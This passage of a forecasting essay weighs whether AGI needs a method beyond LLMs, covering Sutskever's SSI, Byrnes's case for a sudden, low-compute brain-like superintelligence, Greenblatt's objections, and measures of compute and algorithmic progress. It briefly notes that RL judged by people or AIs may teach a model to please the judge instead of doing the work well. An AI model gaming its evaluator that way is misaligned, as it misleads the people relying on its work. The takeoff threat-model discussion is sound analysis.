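Part of the answer may be a better value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but in the simplest kind of RL, a model might take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it receives a score at the end. Sutskever, however, thinks a value function would only make RL more efficient. In his view, the fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

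He takes people as proof that a better method exists. Evolution could explain why they learn to see or walk so easily, but it could not have prepared them for programming or advanced mathematics. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning. However, neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case copying the way people learn would take more compute.

Sutskever says he has ideas about how to do this but can't discuss them openly. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month Nvidia (2026) announced that it had seen some of SSI's secret research and would invest in the company and increase its compute tenfold. Sutskever said the research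 was ready to scale up. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he also said it concerned overlooked aspects of how the brain works. Nvidia's investment is slight evidence that SSI has found something, though Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips.

In August 2026, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that SSI's first product might be close. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, adds that SSI intends the product to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time.

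These ideas now have enough funding for a serious test. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM, which brings the total for LeCun's, Silver's and Sutskever's companies to more than $9 billion. That is still less than Anthropic's computing costs for one quarter of 2026.

### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Sutton and Silver's objection to learning from people rests on a more general argument. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to what a person wrote next. A model gets the best possible score by reproducing the probabilities of human text exactly, mistakes included. Such a model can quickly pick up abilities that took people centuries to develop, but it gets no reward for writing something better than the original.

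This doesn't quite prove there is a ceiling. A model that learns from millions of people can combine knowledge that no single person has. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. In practice, though, models can't learn to solve every problem that appears in their training text, and the text contains few answers that people haven't found.

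Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a more practical way to exceed human ability. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if nobody has written one like it, so a model can be rewarded for something it didn't copy. LLM-based systems have already proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so at least in mathematics, imitation has not kept them at the human level.

The critics can still reply that most of an LLM's ability comes from pretraining, and that RL mainly helps the model use it. RL depends on pretraining to produce some successful attempts, and it learns little from each attempt, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. If a model has an even chance of success, the result of an attempt carries one bit of information. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, even if each attempt runs to thousands of tokens.

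In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested the critics' claim on models trained with RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the original pretrained models solved more when each had a few hundred. RL seemed to make the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without teaching them to solve new kinds of problem. Developers have used far more RL since then, so the result may not hold for today's largest models.

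The critics' case is stronger for work that no program can check, such as running a company or choosing a research question. Developers can ask people or another AI to judge the results, but the model may then learn to please the judge instead of doing the work well. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed Byrnes's separate argument that RL on checkable tasks doesn't turn an imitator into a continual learner, a system that keeps learning while in use. RL can make a model better than humans at one task and still leave it unable to learn the next one on the job.

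### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them in academia and about a fifth in corporate research. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

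The result shows that doubts about LLMs were common among AI researchers, even though Byrnes guessed that nearly everyone in AI safety and governance expected LLMs to be enough. But people chose whether to take part, and relatively few of those who did worked at the companies that build the largest models. Academics may see the limits of a method more clearly than the people selling it, but they also had less access to the best models and less experience of scaling them.

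The question's wording is a bigger problem. Some respondents may have taken "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean only larger pretraining runs, while others may have included RL. Someone who expected a transformer with a new kind of memory to become AGI could also have answered "unlikely". The question also gave no date, so the answers don't indicate how far away AGI is.

When researchers took the survey, reasoning models had been public for at most about six months. Since then, developers have scaled up RL, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). The survey is therefore poor evidence of what researchers think now, though it is good evidence of their views in early 2025.

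### The gaps in late 2026

LLM agents now finish digital projects that take a professional many hours, which they couldn't do without breaking the work into parts. The long-standing criticism that LLMs can't plan is therefore badly out of date for digital work. Physical work is a better test of LeCun's version of the claim. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If LLM-based systems manage that, LeCun's argument will be much weaker, but if a JEPA did it first, that would be the best evidence yet in his favour.

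There has been less progress on continual learning, since developers still normally freeze an LLM's weights before release. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thinks the reason may be economic. If a model learned on the job, each company would need its own copy, and that copy would have to start learning again whenever the developer released a better model. Developers who replace their models every few months have little reason to work on this. That explanation would become less convincing if overall progress slowed and developers still couldn't build models that keep learning.

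Data efficiency is closely related to continual learning. An LLM can pick up a new format from a few examples in its context window, but changing its weights usually takes far more examples. Another commenter imagined an employee who learns 100 times more slowly than a person. A colleague would have to demonstrate a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of the usual five or ten, so a continual learner would be of little use until it also learned efficiently.

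LLMs have become much more reliable but still fall short of a good employee, as the failed projects in the Remote Labor Index and the results of Epoch AI's work tests suggest. This gap is weak evidence that a new method is needed, because reliability has kept rising under the existing one. Weaknesses in continual learning and data efficiency are better evidence, since the usual ways of improving LLMs have done less to fix them.

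### Opposite forecasts from the same belief

People who agree that AGI needs a new method can disagree widely about when it will arrive. Some treat continual learning, planning, data efficiency and reliability as separate scientific problems, and expect each to take many years. Sutskever suspects that a single principle behind good generalisation would solve much of the problem. In November 2025 he said that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but he expected AI that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

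How soon researchers could reach AGI depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding any particular one. If AGI needs one more idea, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. If it needs four, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all in that time is about 18 per cent.

Even if a new method is years away, it may arrive with little warning. LLM progress is easy to follow because companies release new models every few months and outsiders test them. But a company could work on a new method for years without showing the public anything, as SSI has so far. Byrnes, who also thinks LLMs will fall short, expects the change to be sudden and to need surprisingly little compute. Sutskever thinks that when a company releases a human-like learner, its competitors won't immediately know how it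 works, but they will know that it is possible and try to figure it out.

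## The view that a new method would come suddenly and need few chips

Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive suddenly because LLMs will not reach it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that somebody will eventually find a learning algorithm much more like the human brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years, and that superintelligence will follow within about two years, in a world not very different from today's. He thinks a small group could train it on a few chips. "Foom" is an old word among AI safety researchers for a jump of this kind. By Byrnes's account, most of them now think the idea is extremely unlikely or already refuted.

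His argument has five steps. The brain shows that a general learning algorithm exists. The algorithm is simple enough for a genome to specify, but nobody has found it yet. It needs very little compute. Once it can do anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research and development separate it from superintelligence.

### The brain as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. People with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets, even though evolution did not prepare them for most of that. He concludes that a single AI design could also learn whatever job it needed to.

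The genome limits how complicated such an algorithm can be. It has about three billion base pairs, and each carries two bits because it can take one of four values. That makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, to specify the whole body. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, over a thousand times as much. So the genome can't contain most of what an adult knows. It has room for a way of learning, some useful starting structure and drives such as hunger and curiosity.

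But 750 megabytes is enough to hold a complicated algorithm. In a reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, and that the brain looks far more complex. Researchers still needed many years to get LLMs to where they are, so they might also need a long time to make the brain's algorithm work, even if it has a short description.

It is also unclear how different the algorithm would be from deep learning. One commenter, who has modelled a deeper part of the brain, thinks the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does. On that view, LLMs mainly lack something like the structures beneath the cortex, and AGI could be an LLM with those parts added. Another commenter noted that several rival architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from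 scale. Someone else replied that these architectures might all share the same weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten, AGI will likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, because the brain is itself a neural network.

The brain is very good evidence that AGI is possible, and decent evidence that something can learn in ways today's AI can't. It is much weaker evidence that today's AI lacks only one simple idea.

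### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would surely have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, who set out a related argument in 2018 and debated it with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano thinks an extremely valuable technology usually has a slightly worse predecessor that is already quite valuable. In his view, investors notice the predecessor and pay people to improve it, so the value arrives over several years. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

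Byrnes concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to appear suddenly when people could have built it many years earlier. His few exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases, so these two examples are weak evidence about AI.

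Nuclear reactions are a closer comparison. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and built the first self-sustaining reactor four years later. Those four years leave out the hard part, which was discovering fission. Byrnes argues that a gap in nuclear physics had held up progress until that discovery, and that a gap in our understanding of learning could be holding up AI. He also compares the search for a new method to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote.

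In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but still useless as a source of power. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to *k* more, and *k* is below 1, one neutron starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is above 1, the chain can grow without limit. Gradual improvements to a reactor's design can therefore produce a sudden jump in its output.

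This shows that Christiano's pattern has exceptions even when a worse predecessor exists, but not that learning algorithms have a threshold of this kind. Byrnes argues for that threshold separately, based on the difference between imitating people and learning from scratch.

### How ten chips could be enough

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022, with GPT-4 as his reference point. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2×10²² FLOP. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip that can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten of them would need

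2×10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2×10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

This estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed the whole time. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, they would take 58 days. The estimate also assumes that the algorithm suits the chips and that researchers already know how to set up the run. Failed experiments would add to the time.

One gaming card would be much slower. The RTX 4090 does 8.3×10¹³ operations per second by Byrnes's figure, so it would take about 7.6 years. He suggests that a single card might take "many months". That would be right only if the new method needed well under a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or if the card ran faster by using less precise numbers.

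Byrnes based his estimate mostly on the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that the brain's own computation is a good upper limit on what an AGI needs to run. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, so he took 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. That is close to the speed of an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one such card could run a human-level AGI once people had spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient.

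Other estimates vary widely. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, and one of his methods gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The table shows what each rate would mean if an AI had to do as much computation as a brain does in its first 20 years.

| Brain's computation per second | Total over 20 years | Time on ten H100s at full speed |
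|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP | 6×10²¹ FLOP | 1 week |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP | 6×10²² FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6×10²³ FLOP | 2 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6×10²⁵ FLOP | 200 years |

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used 3×10²³ FLOP for a human lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's 2×10²² FLOP would have cost around $13,000. Even the highest total in the table is only about three times GPT-4's, so a large AI company with the algorithm could afford any of these runs. Which estimate is right matters mainly for whether anyone else could afford one.

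Counting operations may overstate what the chips can do, though. In a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one critic accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals per second but pointed out that the signals are sparse, meaning most synapses are inactive at any moment. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, so it would run a brain-like network far below that speed.

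Memory could be a bigger obstacle. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. If a model needed one byte for each, it would take up 100 terabytes. An H100 usually holds 80 gigabytes, so developers would need 1,250 of them just to store the model.

Byrnes doesn't think an AI has to copy all that biology. He compares a neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe as a physical object, though a computer uses it only as a switch. But in 2021, researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one detailed simulated neuron from the cortex. Some of that complexity may be useless, but nobody knows how much.

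Ten chips might be enough, but that is near the low end of a range of estimates that covers at least four orders of magnitude. These figures are all for an algorithm that uses its hardware about as efficiently as the brain does. The first working version might be far less efficient, which is the basis of Greenblatt's main objection.

### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, estimates that developers need millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

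Byrnes's prediction of a sudden change covers only the period after the new method does something impressive that suggests AGI is near, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market. LLMs reached that point long ago. Until the new method does, he expects it to look like probabilistic programming does today, a small field with a few good results and some enthusiastic supporters. Most of the work would be done before anyone else took an interest, so he isn't predicting that the method will be easy to develop.

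Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like AI, unlike an LLM, wouldn't start by imitating people. It would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to match a skilled human, but comparatively little more to far surpass any human. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to follow the same pattern, because whatever lets it reach human understanding without copying people should also let it go beyond that level.

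Developers could also easily improve the AI by giving it more neurons, running it faster, and making copies and merging what the copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look through 100,000 neuroscience papers that would now make more sense.

Byrnes therefore expects the gap to last two years at most. At the low end, a single training run could pass both thresholds in the same week. Developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, so they might never have released a weaker version or used one much themselves.

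He doesn't need AI to speed up AI research for any of this. He borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to improve explosively usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems that do research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks a new method would lower recalcitrance. If it fell by a factor of 100, the same number of people would make progress 100 times as fast.

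### Weaker versions on bigger computers

Greenblatt agrees that a paradigm much better than LLMs might exist, but he expects a weaker version to come first. That version would probably run on a very large cluster, because developers can make up for an inefficient algorithm with more chips. He expects somebody to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, and to use far more hardware to do it.

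He suggests that early versions might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If the brain uses 3×10²³ FLOP over a human lifetime, such a system would need 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 15 times GPT-4's training compute and more than a small group in a basement could manage.

It is hard to say how long the inefficiency would last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, collects three estimates that put the yearly gain in LLM efficiency at roughly three- to fourfold. At threefold a year, a thousandfold improvement would take about six years. Byrnes argues that LLMs leave room for a long series of gains because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not. He may be right, but the rate for a new method can't be measured until the method exists.

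Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. He measures skill in standard deviations among human Go players. A skilled player might be 2 above the median, the best player about 4.5, and a program far beyond any person about 7.5, so an AI has to gain 5.5 to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. If tenfold more compute adds *s* standard deviations, that gain requires 10^(5.5/*s*) times as much compute.

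Greenblatt gets a value of 2 to 4 for *s* from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it improved from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best. From this he estimates that the whole climb would take about 30 to 300 times more compute. He says in his longer discussion that he judged the curve by eye, and that comparing separate, well-designed training runs would be better.

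He expects a smaller gain from each tenfold increase in compute for the kind of AI that can do research. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. His best guess for *s* around the level of top humans is 1.2, with huge error bars. If that value held throughout, an AI would need about 38,000 times more compute instead of 30 to 300 times more.

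These multiples matter less if Byrnes is right that the first version would need few chips. A group that matched a skilled human's abilities with ten H100s would need only 3,000 for a 300-fold increase in compute, and a company could rent those quickly. Even a 38,000-fold increase would take 380,000, which would require a very large but realistic data centre. Greenblatt grants that scaling up could be pretty fast if the data centres for LLMs were already built. But if the first version already filled the world's largest cluster and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 300-fold increase would take about six years. Byrnes's fast takeoff therefore depends partly on his low estimate of the compute needed.

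Games are also unusually well suited to an AI that learns from scratch. AlphaZero could play millions of games, lose most of the early ones without harm and get an exact result each time. A company founder or a biologist can't practise like that. Byrnes would answer that a superintelligence doesn't have to know everything at the start, as long as it can learn much faster than a person. But it might still have to wait for the results of experiments.

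Another commenter used evolution to argue for a gradual path. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. If the brain relies on 20 innovations, researchers who had found only some of them should already have a somewhat useful AI. A third person replied that engineers developed the steam engine in steps, yet someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was added. Byrnes thinks partial versions would do some things, but worse than LLMs, so few people would notice.

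### Mixing the new method with LLMs

A new method could also arrive gradually if developers combined it with existing ones. Greenblatt expects them to add imitation, even if the brain makes little use of it, because they would get results sooner. An early brain-like system that had also learned from huge amounts of human text might be valuable long before one without that training.

Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she will probably ask him what he means. She would learn less if her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. Byrnes distinguishes this from predicting what Bob will say, which he agrees is useful. He expects a system that includes imitation to be no better than an LLM.

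Greenblatt replies that developers only need to find some way to use the data, and it doesn't have to be the brain's way. Experience so far supports him. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and AlphaStar and today's reasoning models also started from human examples. These systems show that imitation and learning from experience can work well together, though none of them is brain-like.

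Byrnes once compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a different scenario, in which LLMs would first automate a lot of human work, and then a new method with vast computing resources would overtake the best people over a year or two. That would still be fast, but it would take more than a small group with few chips.

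### Whether people really learn from less data

Many people believe the brain has a better algorithm because it seems to need much less data. Two essays from June 2026 disagree about how much of this gap is real.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel argues that there is an enormous gap between the amount of data people learn from and the amount LLMs do. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading LLMs train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel also thinks that better data accounts for most of the recent progress in AI, and that models have not become much better at learning from each example.

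*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons between networks that start from nothing and people who, like LeCun's teenage driver, already have years of experience. Developers also have little reason to use less text, because getting more usually costs less than learning more from what they have. Researchers who do try to use less data can make large gains.

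EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, learns a model of a video game, tries out moves in that model before acting, and repeatedly goes back over its past experience. Researchers gave it about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. But it beat the human on only 15 games, and on *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against the human's roughly 70,000. The essay attributes such failures to a lack of background knowledge. The network has to discover the importance of objects that a person would recognise, such as a door or a key.

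The two sides also disagree about what gives people their advantage. One possible explanation is the amount of data that comes through the senses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains. Patel and Byrnes both answer that blind or deaf people are just as intelligent. Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and adds that children could in theory gain a lot by choosing what to learn about, but that their actual choices don't look especially informative. The evidence from blind and deaf people is hard to dismiss, so the senses probably explain little of the gap in general intelligence.

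Evolution is another possible explanation for why people learn from fewer examples than LLMs, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He adds that even a fully pretrained LLM needs examples from hundreds of experts to master a new professional skill, whereas an educated person can learn a programming language without being taught by 100 professors.

The last candidate is size, because larger networks need less data. A widely used formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study gives the pretraining loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of data as

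*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. When a developer splits a fixed amount of compute between them in the best way, the penalty for parameters is β/α times the penalty for data. Now suppose the developer could have infinitely many parameters. Their penalty would vanish, so the data penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without making the loss worse. The developer could therefore reduce the data by a factor of

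(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the study's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If the formula holds, size alone can't explain a gap of 50,000 or more. But the formula only measures how well a model predicts text, and people are worse at that than LLMs. A much larger network could also learn differently if it were trained differently. Branwen hypothesises in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* that very large ordinary networks could generalise like people if developers trained them with much bigger, noisier steps.

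Patel makes the stronger argument about the size of the gap, but a learner that needs little data may still need a lot of chips. Training an ordinary network takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A network with 100 trillion parameters, roughly one per synapse in the human brain, would need 1.2×10²³ FLOP to learn from 200 million tokens, far less than GPT-4 used. If it also had to learn from the equivalent of 100 billion tokens of sights and sounds, it would need 6×10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's total. It would need even more if it kept replaying its experience, as EfficientZero V2 does.

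*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches a similar conclusion. Some methods save both data and compute. In one experiment, a model trained first on simple computer-generated patterns then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. But most ways to save data use extra compute, because the system has to imagine, plan or rehearse more for each real example. The essay says AGI training is unlikely to come within a factor of 1,000 of the best gaming card. By Byrnes's figure for the RTX 4090, a thousand such cards equal about 80 H100s, so a training run could need more than that and still be small by AI company standards.

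Byrnes expects low compute mostly because of his estimate of how much the brain computes, and he has commented that data efficiency is not his main reason. His case would therefore weaken only a little if the gap in data efficiency closed, and confirming the gap wouldn't establish that ten chips are enough.

### The premise that matters most

Byrnes's conclusion depends most on his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. If a brain-like algorithm exists and can eventually run on a gaming card, but improves more slowly than he expects, developers would use weaker versions for years, probably on large clusters and alongside LLMs, and everyone else would have time to react. If he is right about the person-years but the algorithm needs many more chips than he expects, a big company could still build superintelligence with little warning, but a small group could not.

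This premise also has the least direct evidence. The brain shows what a finished brain-like algorithm could do, but not how useful an AI would be halfway through its development. AlphaZero is the main example of an AI that passed quickly through the range of human ability, but it learned games whose rules were fully known and which it could practice as much as it needed. Greenblatt's account fits most of AI's history better, but that history includes no brain-like algorithm, so it can't rule out Byrnes's account.

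The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a new method that did something valuable that LLMs couldn't, attracted money and researchers, and then took hundreds of person-years to get much further. He accepts this test more or less explicitly, saying he can't think of any bottleneck that would let a method look impressive but keep it below superintelligence through that much work. LeCun's JEPA systems aren't such a case yet, because their successes on simple control tasks fall short of Byrnes's threshold. SSI's plan to increase its compute tenfold is only slight evidence for Greenblatt's view that a new method would need large clusters, since any well-funded AI company would probably buy more chips.

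A successful hybrid would also be evidence against his view. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that an LLM can't acquire the ability to keep learning just by imitating people, but leaves open whether developers could add that ability some other way. If they did, and the resulting system learned a job over several months and became steadily more useful without a sudden jump, that would be good evidence that new methods can arrive gradually through LLMs.

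We would learn much less from years without a promising rival to LLMs. Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so both he and people who think no such method exists would predict such years.

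## Whether past shifts made the field move faster

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI, even for someone who thinks LLMs will never reach AGI. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading labs try out ideas they already have, before progress resumes at about the same rate. Others, such as Byrnes, expect a new method to speed up the whole field.

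Only deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models have enough data to test these claims. Each seems to have sped something up, though by less than the word "revolution" suggests. Much of deep learning's effect came from people buying more chips.

### Compute and errors after 2010

According to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, the training compute of AI systems doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, roughly as fast as chips were improving. Some time between 2010 and 2012, it began to double about every six months. At that rate, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, compared with about eightfold at the old rate.

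A later analysis by Epoch AI found that most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending, and less from better hardware. Researchers may also have started from an unusually low base. Epoch AI suggests there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning experiments were small compared with the computers people could have used. Growth in the largest training runs then slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Developers may have used up the spare capacity by then, but the data can't establish what caused the slowdown.

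Results improved faster too, at least in image recognition. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 15 per cent in 2012, and other deep networks cut it to about 11 per cent in 2013, 7 per cent in 2014 and less than 4 per cent in 2015. The rate fell by less than a tenth in the year before AlexNet and by between a quarter and a half in each of the three years after it.

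Alexander is right that the older method had stalled. The runner-up in 2012, which used hand-designed features, did no better than the winner of 2011. But progress then became several times faster than it had been before the stall, and stayed that way for years. The evidence is thin, since the contest only began in 2010 and image recognition was one of the tasks that suited deep learning best.

Alexander points out that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so a lab that believed in a new method could give it a huge amount of compute almost at once. But labs have much less room to scale up than they did in 2010. After that first jump, compute for the new method could grow only as fast as labs could add chips, as is already true for LLMs.

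### Measuring better algorithms

AI progress depends on how efficiently developers use compute as well as how much they use. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²² FLOP in 2020, and in 2022 another lab gets the same score with 10²¹ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has then improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

This simple approach needs several models with the same ability and known training compute, and few such models exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, instead fitted one formula to about 230 models. Each model had scores, either published or measured by the team, for how well it predicted standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text.

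They began with the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss falls as a model's parameters *N* and training data *D* increase. Then they replaced *N* with an "effective" number of parameters,

effective *N* = *N* × e^(*g* × years),

and did the same for *D*. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of parameters. The value of *g* that fits the data best shows how fast algorithms improved.

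By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain was about 22,000-fold. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023.) That figure comes from extending the yearly rate over the whole period, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by close to that much. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so it contributed more than better algorithms did.

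Ho and his co-authors also estimated that the transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, with an uncertainty range of 3.3-fold to 46-fold. They then compared the rate of improvement before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but only the 2017 cut-off, the year the transformer was introduced, made much difference. The test was too weak to detect a small change.

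On these numbers, the transformer seems to have brought two years' worth of progress at once, after which the field moved not much faster than before. That would fit Alexander's view fairly well. But the formula assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally, which seems to be wrong for the transformer.

### Taking the transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They trained a small modern transformer, swapped one part for an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

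The parts included the function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs, the way the network keeps track of word order, the step that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range, and the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the leading design for language before the transformer), multiply to 21.7-fold, but the team measured a gain of 7.9-fold when it combined the changes, because the gains overlapped.

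Other papers give rough estimates for improvements that Gundlach and his co-authors didn't test. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of about 1.6. Combined with the improvements they did test, these come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

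So they ran a second set of experiments at different scales. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which had the parts that were usual in 2017. The models were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The two kinds of transformer improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, but the LSTM improved more slowly. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the team found that the remaining loss was proportional to

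*C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the modern transformer,

where *C* is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39, to match a transformer trained with *C*. Its disadvantage grows as *C*^0.39, so it gets about 2.4 times worse with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extended to the compute that developers used in 2017, the gap is about 77-fold.

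The other scale-dependent innovation corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With 100 times as much compute, a developer who followed this rule would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold. Following the earlier rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as runs grew.

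In the latest version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3×10²² FLOP. The total gain comes to 3,360-fold:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else).

The first two account for 88 per cent of the gain, counted in doublings. The paper's first version put their share at 91 per cent for the larger budgets of 2025, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab that produced the paper.

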